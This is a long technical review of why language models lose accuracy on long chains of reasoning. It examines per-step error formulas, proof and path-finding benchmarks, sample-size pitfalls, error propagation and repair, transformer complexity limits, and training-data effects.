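ProofGrid shows that an average slip rate can be misleading. The formula would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 17 lines and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 12, based on their slip rates on the faulty-circuit problems, yet Gemini got far more of the proofs right. One reason is that slips cluster. Another is that the rates count only the slips that Arkoudas and Batzoglou could repair automatically. To predict success, an error rate must also cover every other way a proof can fail, including invalid arguments and unfinished proofs, and Claude failed mostly by leaving proofs unfinished.

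Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the formula with results on a more practical task, in which 19 models had to complete series of linked requests to simulated web services. The models also attempted each subtask as a separate problem. For series of 20 subtasks, multiplying the separate success rates gave 41%, but the models actually succeeded 74% of the time. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A model that copes with the early parts of a scenario tends to cope with the later parts, and the grading covered only the last subtask and the earlier results that mattered for it. A proof checker requires every step to be correct, so a gap this large is less likely in formal proofs.

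*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects to applying the formula to every token. It estimates that 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that reliability depends on a few key decisions, whose number grows more slowly than the text. This may well be true of ordinary prose, but each new step in a chain of deductions is a key decision, so the number of decisions grows as fast as the proof.

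### When longer tasks make each step harder

Extrapolating from short problems can also give too high an estimate. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list, then add the next entry in the other. Each of the 100 problems had a 24-step and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times.

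The model made more errors on the same arithmetic steps when the task was longer. When the task ended at step 24, the model made an error somewhere in steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time. When the task continued to step 48, it did so 13.4% of the time. These rates work out at 0.3% and 2.4% per step, which give 50% horizons of 229 and 29 steps.

Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did worse on shared steps when the task was longer. In ProLong's test with programs of equal length, long programs also lowered accuracy, even on questions that needed no deduction. Per-step accuracy measured on short problems is therefore an unreliable predictor of results on long ones.

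### When a test mixes easy and hard problems

Some accuracy curves fall quickly and then flatten, as Claude's did on the grid. A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce this shape even if the model doesn't become more reliable after the early steps. Suppose that *p* is 0.999 at every step for half of the problems in a test and 0.9 at every step for the other half. Average accuracy is 67% at 10 steps, 48% at 50 and 45% at 100. The curve flattens because by 50 steps the model fails nearly all the hard problems and still solves most of the easy ones.

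Researchers have had this argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon should then be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that it was four to six times as long. In the invented mixture above, the 50% horizon is about 33 steps and the 80% horizon is about 5, a ratio of nearly seven.

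Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao proved that accuracy curves can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce identical curves. To settle the question, researchers have to record where the first error occurs in each attempt.

### A cliff in depth can be a slope in steps

The choice of horizontal axis can make a steady decline in accuracy look like a sudden collapse. In ProLong, the median number of rules in a proof rises from 9 at depth 4 to 95 at depth 10. The first chart shows how often a hypothetical model would get a whole proof right at each depth if it applied each rule correctly 99% of the time, regardless of the proof's length.

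```
Depth   Rules   Whole proof right
  0        0    #########################  100%
  2        3    ########################    97%
  4        9    #######################     91%
  6       23    ####################        79%
  8       51    ###############             60%
 10       95    ##########                  38%
 12      202    ###                         13%
 14      320    #                            4%
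 16      666                                 0%
```

The model looks reliable up to depth 4 and useless by depth 14, so someone might well report a limit of about depth 8. The second chart plots the same model's accuracy against the number of rules.

```
Rules   Whole proof right
    0   #########################  100%
   50   ###############             61%
  100   #########                   37%
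  150   ######                      22%
  200   ###                         13%
  250   ##                           8%
  300   #                            5%
```

Accuracy falls by about 40% of its current value with every 50 rules added to the proof, so the drop is steepest at the start and there is no sudden cliff. The apparent cliff at depth 8 arises because proof length starts to grow very quickly there.

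This invented model comes close to ProLong's real results. If it answers "unprovable" whenever it makes a mistake, it gets all the unprovable queries right and a share *p*ᴺ of the provable ones, so its score is ½ + ½*p*ᴺ. The last column below gives the average for the four open models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested most closely.

| Depth | Expected score if *p* = 0.99 | Measured score |
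|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | 69% | 70% |

Given this match, the fall in ProLong's scores up to depth 10 is not evidence of a sudden breakdown. The match does not prove that the models' error rate was constant, though, because long programs caused mistakes even at depth 0, where the formula predicts none.

A constant error rate per step gives a baseline for identifying a real cliff in accuracy. At a constant rate, doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so 90% becomes 81%, then 66%, then 43%. Falling from 90% to 5% takes about 28 times as many steps. If a model's accuracy falls that far when the steps only double or triple, the model must be making more errors per step on the longer problems or failing in some other way.

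Apple's Tower of Hanoi results look less dramatic if we assume a constant error rate per move. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so R1's 18% accuracy at eight disks would fall to about 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten. With 25 attempts at each size, R1 would probably score zero at ten disks even if its error rate per move did not rise.

### How many trials a threshold needs

Small samples can make a threshold appear where none exists. On the pointer task, Claude scored 68% at 20 steps, 80% at 25, 58% at 30 and 70% at 35. With 40 trials per length, the margin of error is 13 to 16 points on either side, so the fall from 80% to 58% could, on its own, be mistaken for the start of a collapse.

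Converting accuracy into steps increases the uncertainty further. Gemini solved half of the 15-step pointer problems, which suggests a horizon of 15 steps. With 40 trials, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, which the formula converts to horizons of about 10 to 25 steps. Fitting all ten lengths together narrows the range to between 12 and 15 steps, but this assumes the formula is correct. At five steps, the fitted formula predicts that Gemini will solve 77% of the problems, but Gemini solved 55%.

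Scores of zero and 100% are uncertain when they come from only a few problems. A model that fails all of ten problems, the number DeepRD has for each setting, could have a true success rate of up to 26%. That upper limit falls to 7% with 40 failures out of 40, and to 1.5% with 200 out of 200. Likewise, a model that solves all ten problems could have a true accuracy as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time at a given length, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure.

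Those trials also have to be different problems. In APIFlow-Bench, each model attempted the series of 20 subtasks 55 times, but only across 11 scenarios, with five attempts at each. Wan and colleagues calculated that treating all 55 attempts as independent would have made the margin of error look about half its real size.

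## Finding the cause: accumulated errors and the limits of the architecture

A falling accuracy curve shows how often a model fails, but not why. Two of the proposed causes would affect nearly all current language models. One is that a small mistake early in a chain of reasoning spoils every later step that depends on it. The other is that the transformer, the network design these models share, may be unable to do enough steps in sequence or to keep exact track of a changing situation. There is good evidence that both contribute, but no one has shown that either sets a fixed number of steps beyond which models must fail.

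### How one missed link ruins an answer

Rameshkumar and colleagues read some of R1's reasoning traces to see where its path-finding went wrong. They chose problems with a lookahead of 300 or more and classified the mistakes in two samples, one where R1 had wrongly answered that there was no path and one where it had given a wrong path.

| Mistake in the trace | "No path" answers | Wrong paths |
|---|---|---|
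| Missed a link partway along the path | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Missed one of the links from the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Used a link that does not exist | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one "no path" trace, R1 reached point 860 and wrote that the link (860, 227) "is not listed", although the prompt contained it. In failures of this kind, R1 doesn't follow the correct branch because it missed the link. It then searches the wrong branch without further mistakes and correctly finds that this branch does not lead to the goal. Wrong paths usually took two mistakes. In 11 of the 20, R1 missed a real link and also invented one, which produced a path through the wrong branch.

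Dziri, Lu and colleagues described this pattern in *Faith and Fate* (2023) as a propagation error, in which one early step goes wrong and the later steps calculate correctly from the wrong value. A reader who checks only the last few lines of such a trace will miss the error.

The samples are small, and they cover only one model because OpenAI does not publish the traces of o3 and o3-mini. Still, newer models fail in a similar way. GPT-5.5 on ProLong and gpt-oss-120b in the test by Juran and colleagues also rejected provable statements over supposedly missing information that was in the prompt.

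Propagation explains why a single mistake is enough to make a proof fail, but not why the model makes it. Accuracy depends on how often a model makes mistakes and how often it corrects them before it answers. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never corrects any, its 50% horizon is 69 steps. If it corrects nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the horizon rises to 693 steps. A model could therefore handle much longer proofs without making mistakes any less often.

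### Planting errors to measure repair

Two studies from early 2026 measured the repair rate by inserting mistakes on purpose. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a primary-school maths problem and had them finish it. In one version, an equation in those steps was wrong. In one problem, adding 42 buttons to 14 should give 56, but the altered solution gave 54. GPT-4o mini carried on from 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

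| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The small models often carried the error forward, while most of the large ones lost little or no accuracy. Each test had 100 problems, so differences of a few points between the large models could be due to chance.

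Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested something closer to what happens inside a long proof by altering each model's own reasoning trace. They used nine open-weight reasoning models and 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each trace at one of five points, inserted text such as a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and let the model continue eight times.

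In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in more than half of their eight attempts. Early insertions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

Recovery usually began with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of an undisturbed trace, but their share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the trace without changing its content, most of these phrases disappeared, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. For most models, the reworded traces also ended much sooner. The phrases seem to be part of how these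 models repair mistakes, although rewording may have changed other things too.

Repair also depends on which model continues the trace. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model after an insertion, while the smallest model succeeded on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B.

These results show that errors don't always spread, which rules out the simplest version of the explanation. But they probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes on deep proofs. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model could already solve, and the problems in *Fragile Thoughts* are short enough to rework from the beginning. The inserted mistakes are also easier to notice than R1's. A false equation is visibly false, and an invented fact tends to clash with something nearby. To find a missed link, a model has to search a prompt with hundreds of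 links again, and nothing in the trace indicates that it should.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The second explanation is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through all of them, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, so a longer problem gets more parallel work but no more steps in sequence.

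Theorists describe this limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³. The gates can compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is true if more than half of its inputs are true. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written reasoning inside TC⁰.

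Working out whether a formula is true seems to need more than that. In the formula below, for example, A is false and B, C and D are true.

```
((A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C)  ∨  (D ∧ ¬B)
 (true   ∧ false) ∨ (true ∧ false)
      false       ∨      false
                false
```

Each line depends on the one above it, and a more deeply nested formula needs more lines, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Sam Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating formulas is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the size of the input. Tracking a long series of rearrangements of five or more objects is equally hard.

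Complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no transformer can evaluate every formula in a single pass, however well it is trained. This conclusion depends on a conjecture that was still unproven when the main papers on transformers relied on it in 2023 and 2024, though it may have been settled since.

Even if the conjecture is true, the result does not predict where a given model will fail, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. A large enough transformer can handle any fixed length in one pass. For example, Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained a very small model that chose the next proof step at lookaheads of up to 256 without writing out any intermediate steps, although theorists believe that graph search also lies outside TC⁰.

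### Why writing steps down removes the limit

A model that writes a reasoning trace makes one pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes. A model with 80 layers can therefore apply up to 80,000 layers in sequence over a trace of 1,000 tokens. In the example above, it can write the second line, use that to work out the third, and so on, with only a little work in each pass.

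Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a formal version of this idea in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, transformers that may write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Evaluating a formula, checking a proof and answering a ProLong query all belong to P. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that when transformers with limited numerical precision write out intermediate steps, a fixed number of layers can solve problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grow.

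The proofs work by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time:

1. The trace records every move of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and whether it went left or right.
2. To find the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves.
3. It looks back for the last symbol written at that position.
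4. It applies the machine's rule to that symbol and writes down the next move.

A transformer can imitate any Turing machine by writing out its steps, provided it can write as many as it needs. The architecture therefore sets no fixed limit on the number of steps such a model can carry out.

That describes what the network could do with some setting of its weights. The mathematicians choose the weights by hand, and the lookup in step 3 has to be exact every time. The theorems don't imply that training will find such weights. A real model also has a limited context window, which limits the length of its traces, but the accuracy of R1 and o3-mini collapsed on DeepRD with plenty of room left.

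The theory explains why models do much worse on long chains when they have to answer immediately, as in *ImplicitHop*, and why reasoning models outperform ordinary ones on deep problems. It does not explain why R1, which can write out every step, overlooks a link that is in the prompt.

### Theorems that have no short proof

For some problems, writing more steps is impractical because the number required is astronomical. Resolution is a simple proof system that many automatic provers use. Its one rule combines two "or" statements, deriving B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. This limit comes from resolution itself, so it applies to any language model, conventional program or person using it.

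A stronger proof system can avoid the problem. Buss showed in 1987 that Hilbert systems have proofs of the pigeonhole principle whose length grows only polynomially, because formulas in these systems can express counting. Natural deduction also has polynomial-length proofs of the principle. A model that fails on a pigeonhole problem may therefore be using a poor method for a theorem with a manageable proof, much like a solver that tries every combination in ProofGrid's pyramids.

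It is unknown whether every proof system has some theorems that need very long proofs. Proving that every system does would show that P is not equal to NP, settling the best-known open question in computer science. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary propositional argument is valid. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, no transformer could then settle every such argument with a trace of polynomial length.

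But long proofs can't explain most of the failures in the earlier tests. Arkoudas and Batzoglou included only pigeonhole problems for which an automatic prover had found a proof of fewer than 300 steps. DeepRD's paths are exactly as long as the lookahead, and a ProLong proof uses each rule once.

### A claimed ceiling at 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* makes the stronger claim that attention causes transformers to lose exact track of a changing state, even when they write out every step. Attention is the part of each layer that draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a fixed amount of weight among the earlier tokens. As the text gets longer, that weight may spread more thinly.

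The main test, PermutationProbe, uses lists of 8, 12 or 16 numbers. The model has to turn one order into another by swapping neighbours, and it writes out the list after every swap:

```
3 1 4 2 5     start
1 3 4 2 5     swap 1st and 2nd
1 3 2 4 5     swap 3rd and 4th
1 2 3 4 5     swap 2nd and 3rd
```

The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which is three here. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the list closer to the target, so a model does not have to search. Across 12 models, the newest from November 2025, accuracy fell below 50% at depths of 19 to 31 swaps.

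The explanation modifies the constant-error formula so that the error rate grows with every step. At step *d*, the rate is

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d* / *L*

where ε₀ is the rate at the start, γ describes how quickly attention gets worse, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. For GPT-4o, the fitted values give a rate of 2% at the start plus 0.1 percentage points per step, or 4% at step 20 and 6% at step 40. The chance of *d* correct steps in a row is then at most about

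exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

which reaches one half at 22 steps. A constant rate of 2% would put that point at 34.

The next table compares GPT-4o's results with the predictions of this formula and of a constant 3.1% error rate, the paper's average after a correct step. Both predictions use the midpoint of each range.

| Swaps needed | Measured | Growing error rate | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
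| 1–10 | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| 11–20 | 65% | 65% | 61% |
| 21–30 | 43% | 43% | 45% |
| 31–40 | 26% | 26% | 33% |
| 41–50 | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Over 50 | 7% | 7% | 17% |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. A growing error rate matches the results closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula's parameters were estimated from these same results. The curve also has a simpler possible explanation. Problems that need more swaps use longer lists, which are harder to copy correctly at every step, so the error rate could be higher on deep problems from the first swap without growing along the way. *The Deterministic Horizon* acknowledges that PermutationProbe can't separate these two explanations. On four other kinds of task, two of which vary depth without changing the size of the state, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at a similar depth, 19 to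 24 steps. This supports the existence of a horizon but doesn't show that the error rate grows within a trace.

Another paper from 2026, *The Deterministic Horizon: Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems*, has the same main title but defines the horizon as the depth up to which the error rate of each step stays below one half. A model with an error rate near one half per step would almost never complete a long chain, so numbers from the two papers are not comparable.

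### Which parts of the argument are proved

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a flawless trace is at most e raised to minus the sum of the step error rates | Proved, for any step-by-step process |
| The error rate grows in proportion to the number of steps taken | Assumed, then fitted; a more flexible curve fits better |
| GPT-4o's horizon is 22 steps | Follows by algebra from the fitted values |
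| There is an upper limit on the information that attention can carry | Derived, but from assumptions about how attention heads store and share information |
| Weakening attention makes the error rate grow | Not derived; rests on a correlation |
| The horizon is 0.314 × √(heads × head size) | Fitted to four models |

The proved part isn't specific to transformers and would apply equally to a clerk copying figures. It also concerns traces without errors, but a model that notices and corrects a mistake can still give a correct answer.

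The upper limit on attention is far too high to matter here. In bits, it is the number of heads times the base-2 logarithm of the context length times the square root of the head size, which is how many numbers each head works with. Llama 3.3 70B has 64 heads of size 128 and a context of about 128,000 tokens, so its limit is about 12,300 bits. For a list of 16 numbers, 45 bits are enough to specify any of the 16! possible orders. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself concludes that total capacity does not limit the models.

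The architectural explanation relies on the idea that attention spreads too thinly. In five open-weight models, steps at which attention was more spread out were less accurate, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But attention also spreads out steadily as a trace gets longer, so anything else that gets worse towards the end of a trace would produce a similar correlation. Stronger evidence would come from changing how widely attention spreads at a given step and measuring whether accuracy changes too.

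The formula for the horizon has a similar weakness. All four models have heads of the same size, so only the number of heads varies, and models with more heads are also larger overall. According to the paper, a formula based on total size fits equally well.

### Did fine-tuning hit a ceiling?

If the limit is architectural, more training should not change it much. To test this, *The Deterministic Horizon* trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,000 correct solutions. The abstract reports a gain of less than three percentage points. On problems with more than 20 swaps, the gain was 0.9 points.

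| Swaps needed | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 0.4 |
| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 |

The paper's explanation is that training can lower the starting error rate ε₀ but not the rate at which errors grow. But its formula does not predict the results in this table. If a lower ε₀ caused the gain on the shortest problems, ε₀ must have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points. Over 25 steps, a reduction of that size should have raised accuracy on problems with 21 to 30 swaps by about ten points, but accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

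In each of the first three rows, accuracy instead rose by 6% or 7% of its previous value. This would happen if training removed some failures that are equally common at every length, such as answers in the wrong format, but barely changed the accuracy of each step. The experiment would then show only that this round of training did not make the steps more accurate, not that no training could.

Different training has raised such limits considerably, as it did for the much smaller model that Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained. Their task is different, but their result shows why one fine-tuning run on one small model can't establish an upper limit.

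### Do the models share a ceiling?

*The Deterministic Horizon* also reports that different models tend to fail on the same problems. The correlations between pairs of models range from 0.81 to 0.91, and adjusting for depth lowers the figure to 0.73. Training could still be the cause, although an earlier version of the paper ruled it out on this evidence, because developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. Some problems may also be harder for any solver than others of the same depth, for example because their lists are longer.

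The horizons themselves vary a good deal:

| Model | Solved beyond 20 swaps | 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 28 |
| o3 | 38% | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40% | 29 |
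| o3-mini | 42% | 31 |

The rows for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are hard to believe. Llama solved fewer of the deep problems than GPT-4o did, yet its 50% point is six swaps later. For both figures to be right, Llama's accuracy would have to stay at about 50% up to 30 swaps and then average only about 5% on everything deeper. The paper's formula can't produce such a drop, because with a 50% point of 28 it gives an average of at least 20% on those deeper problems. Qwen's row has the same problem, but milder. These two models supply half of the data behind the formula that links the horizon to the number of attention heads.

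The remaining rows suggest that training matters. All four reasoning models rank near the top, including o3-mini, which is ten months older than Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because R1 is V3 with further training, which changes a network's weights but not its number of layers or heads. On DeepRD's path-finding problems, R1 stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than V3, whereas the two would fail at the same point if the architecture alone set the limit. Part of that gap may come from V3 running out of tokens, but R1 also did far better on the small graphs in NLGraph.

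Results from other tasks also make a general limit of about 30 steps unlikely. R1 solved 18% of Apple's eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 255 moves. If its success rate had already fallen to 50% at 29 moves, a constant error rate per move would have left it solving only about 0.2% of these puzzles, and a growing error rate even fewer. GPT-5 kept a correct running total over lists of more than 2,000 words. Both tasks have a smaller state to track than a list of 16 numbers, so these results are consistent with the PermutationProbe results, but they show that the number of steps a transformer can manage depends heavily on what each step involves.

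Attention may still be one reason models lose track, and the larger model did better in both the Llama and Qwen families. But the architecture can't explain the difference between V3 and R1, which came entirely from training.

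## Finding the cause: training data and the length of reasoning

Training could produce a complexity ceiling in two ways. A model trained only on short proofs may fail on longer ones, and a model that has learned to keep its reasoning short may stop before completing the necessary steps. In either case, different training should move the ceiling.

### Training on Hilbert proofs

Length generalization is the ability to solve problems that need more steps than those in training. In 2023 Abulhair Saparov and colleagues gave four language models a few worked proofs in the prompt, then asked for proofs that were longer or combined the rules in new ways. The models handled new combinations but had difficulty with longer proofs. Because the models saw only a few examples in the prompt, the study left open how much training on proofs would help.

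Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained two small Llama models on 9,000 computer-generated Hilbert proofs. The only connective was ⇒, and the only rule was modus ponens. Their generator works backwards:

1. It picks a random formula B as the goal.
2. It picks another random formula A. Since B follows from A and A ⇒ B, these two become the new goals.
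3. It repeats step 2 for some goals and turns others into premises. A goal that fits an axiom pattern needs no further proof.
4. It stops at the chosen depth.

The training proofs had depths of 7, 10 and 13. For some of the training, Xia and colleagues replaced single letters with whole formulas, so that a proof of P ⇒ P became a proof of (Q ⇒ R) ⇒ (Q ⇒ R) with the same steps. A proof checker marked the results.

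| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with one to nine worked examples | 67% | 48% | 26% |
| Llama 8B, before training | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Llama 8B, trained | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 8B, trained with replaced letters | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama 1B, trained with replaced letters | 54% | 30% | 4% |

Xia and colleagues round GPT-4o's 67% to 70% in their introduction. The comparison favors Llama, which had thousands of examples to learn from, and the two middle rows are more informative. Replacing letters raised accuracy at depth 10 from 40% to 66% without changing the network or the structure of the proofs, so many of the failures at that depth came from the training data.

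The same can't be said of depth 13, because a third of the training proofs had that depth and Llama 8B still failed on two thirds of the test problems. With about 50 problems per depth, Llama 8B's lead over GPT-4o at depth 13 could be due to chance. Deeper problems were also larger in other ways, because A ⇒ B contains the whole of B and the formulas grow as the generator works backwards.

Xia and colleagues also tested depths of up to 28, but the 8B model stayed reasonably accurate only up to 13, the greatest depth in its training. They argue that any method should get worse with depth because deciding validity is hard in the worst case. Worst-case difficulty describes the hardest problems as they grow, but it doesn't predict at what depth accuracy will fall on random ones. Accuracy also improved as the training set grew from 1,500 to 9,000 proofs, so more data might have raised it further.

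### Four kinds of problem in PITA

Tong and colleagues studied length generalization with far more data. Their dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million propositional statements with Lean proofs, and the model has to decide whether each statement is true under every assignment. In their title, "boule" (a round loaf) refers to subsets with great variety and short proofs, and "baguette" refers to subsets with little variety and long proofs.

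| Subset | Statements | Number | Average tokens, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any mix of "and", "or" and "if", with up to 5 atoms | 3.6 million | 400 |
| Imply | Only "if", with up to 7 atoms | 11 million | 1,100 |
| Or | If P, then Q₁ or Q₂ or Q₃ and so on | 8.7 million | 9,000 |
| Pigeonhole | Certain pigeons must share a hole | 51,000 | 20,000 |

Full and Imply are the boules. An Or statement is true exactly when P is one of the Qs. In a small pigeonhole problem, pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or 3, and pigeon 2 is in hole 3. The statement that they must share hole 2 or hole 3 is false, because pigeon 1 can be in hole 1.

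A conventional program wrote the proofs by trying the possible steps in a fixed order. The proofs include its failed attempts, each followed by a command to go back. For a false statement, the "proof" is a record of every option failing.

Tong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on each subset separately, using only statements whose proofs were no longer than the median. One version of each model wrote a proof before giving its verdict, and the other gave its verdict immediately. Both did well on new statements with proofs in the same length range. The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's results on statements with longer proofs. The model had 32 billion parameters, except on Pigeonhole, where computing costs limited it to 7 billion.

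| Subset | Verdict at once | Proof first | Proof first, but no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 79% | 88% | 2% |
| Imply | 35% | 76% | 2% |
| Or | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Pigeonhole | 83% | 37% | 49% |

Writing a proof raised accuracy on the boules but lowered it on the baguettes, and the other two model families showed the same pattern. On Pigeonhole, the 7B model that answered immediately scored up to 50 points higher than the one that wrote a proof.

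The gap on Imply comes partly from the labels. In training, 99% of the Imply statements were true, but in the test 86% were false. The model that answered at once still mostly answered "true". If true and false statements count equally, it scores 59%, compared with 67% to 70% for the model that wrote proofs.

Models that learn to write proofs also see far more text in training, which might explain their advantage. To test this, Tong and colleagues continued training a model that already wrote proofs, either on verdicts only or on more proofs. The version that kept writing proofs did better on Full (82% against 69%) and Imply (57% against 30%). To get the benefit, a model therefore has to write proofs during the test as well as train on them.

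### Why writing proofs hurt on the pigeonhole problems

On Pigeonhole, the model that wrote proofs failed to reach a verdict within 32,000 tokens in about half of its attempts, which counted as errors. When it finished, it was right about 72% of the time. Failure to finish thus accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap.

Pigeonhole examples average about 20,000 tokens, and the test used the longer half of them, so some correct proofs may have been too long for the limit. If so, the result has the same flaw as Apple's results on its largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

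The proofs were also poor. In a separate check of 100 pigeonhole statements, the 7B model called 15 true and gave a valid proof of none. But it followed the search quite well at first, with the first 82% of its steps valid on average.

Immediate answers may have succeeded on the pigeonhole statements because a model could do well by learning 36 answers, without reasoning about longer proofs. Tong and colleagues made all 51,000 statements from 36 sets of conditions by placing the brackets in every possible way, and moving the brackets within a series of "and"s or "or"s doesn't change whether a statement is true. The model recognised every true statement and 81% of the false ones, so it wasn't simply repeating one answer. There is also a shortcut for Or, because the model only has to look for P in a list.

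So the baguettes are weak evidence that models should skip the proof on deep problems in general. Tong and colleagues think that for tasks that are both very varied and very deep, making long traces work better is more promising than doing without them.

### A smaller task with a theory

To see whether the pattern was peculiar to PITA, Tong and colleagues trained very small transformers, with a single layer, on separate chains of symbols:

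```
a1 → a2 → a3 → a4 → a5
b1 → b2 → b3 → b4 → b5
c1 → c2 → c3 → c4 → c5
```

The model must output "yes" if one symbol leads to another, as with a1 and a4, and "no" if it doesn't, as with a1 and b4. The two symbols are at most a few links apart in training and further apart in the test. One version gets only the two symbols, while the other also gets a trace that lists the second symbol's whole chain. The task becomes deeper with longer chains and more varied with more chains.

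| | Answer at once | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs, with *B* chains | Falls in proportion to 1/*B*² | Stays high |
| Longest chain that a network of width *H* can learn | Grows like *H* | Grows like √*H* |
| Number of chains that it can learn | Grows like *H*² | Grows like *H*² |

A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each symbol. Doubling the width doubles the length of chain that a model can learn if it answers at once, but adds only about 41% for a model with a trace.

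The trace helps with distant pairs because it makes them look like near ones. The pair a1 and a5 contains the same symbols as the pair a1 and a2 once each is followed by the rest of the chain. These networks ignore the order of the symbols before the last one, so a network that has learned the near pairs also gets the distant ones right. Without a trace, a symbol appears in "no" pairs with symbols from every other chain. As the number of chains grows, the network becomes more likely to answer "no" on unfamiliar pairs, and nearly all its errors are "no" answers.

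Long traces cause a different problem. The networks give roughly equal attention weight to every symbol, so in a chain of 30 symbols, each gets about a thirtieth of the total. The symbol that decides the answer becomes harder to pick out as the trace grows. This resembles the architectural explanation, in which attention spreads too thinly, but here the networks learned to spread it that way.

In a November 2026 summary for general readers, Tong and colleagues suggest that this dilution is why traces hurt on long chains. But it can't explain the main failure on Pigeonhole, which is failing to finish, because the analysis gives the network a complete and correct trace. The paper claims less than the summary, presenting the small task as a comparison and not as an explanation of the larger models.

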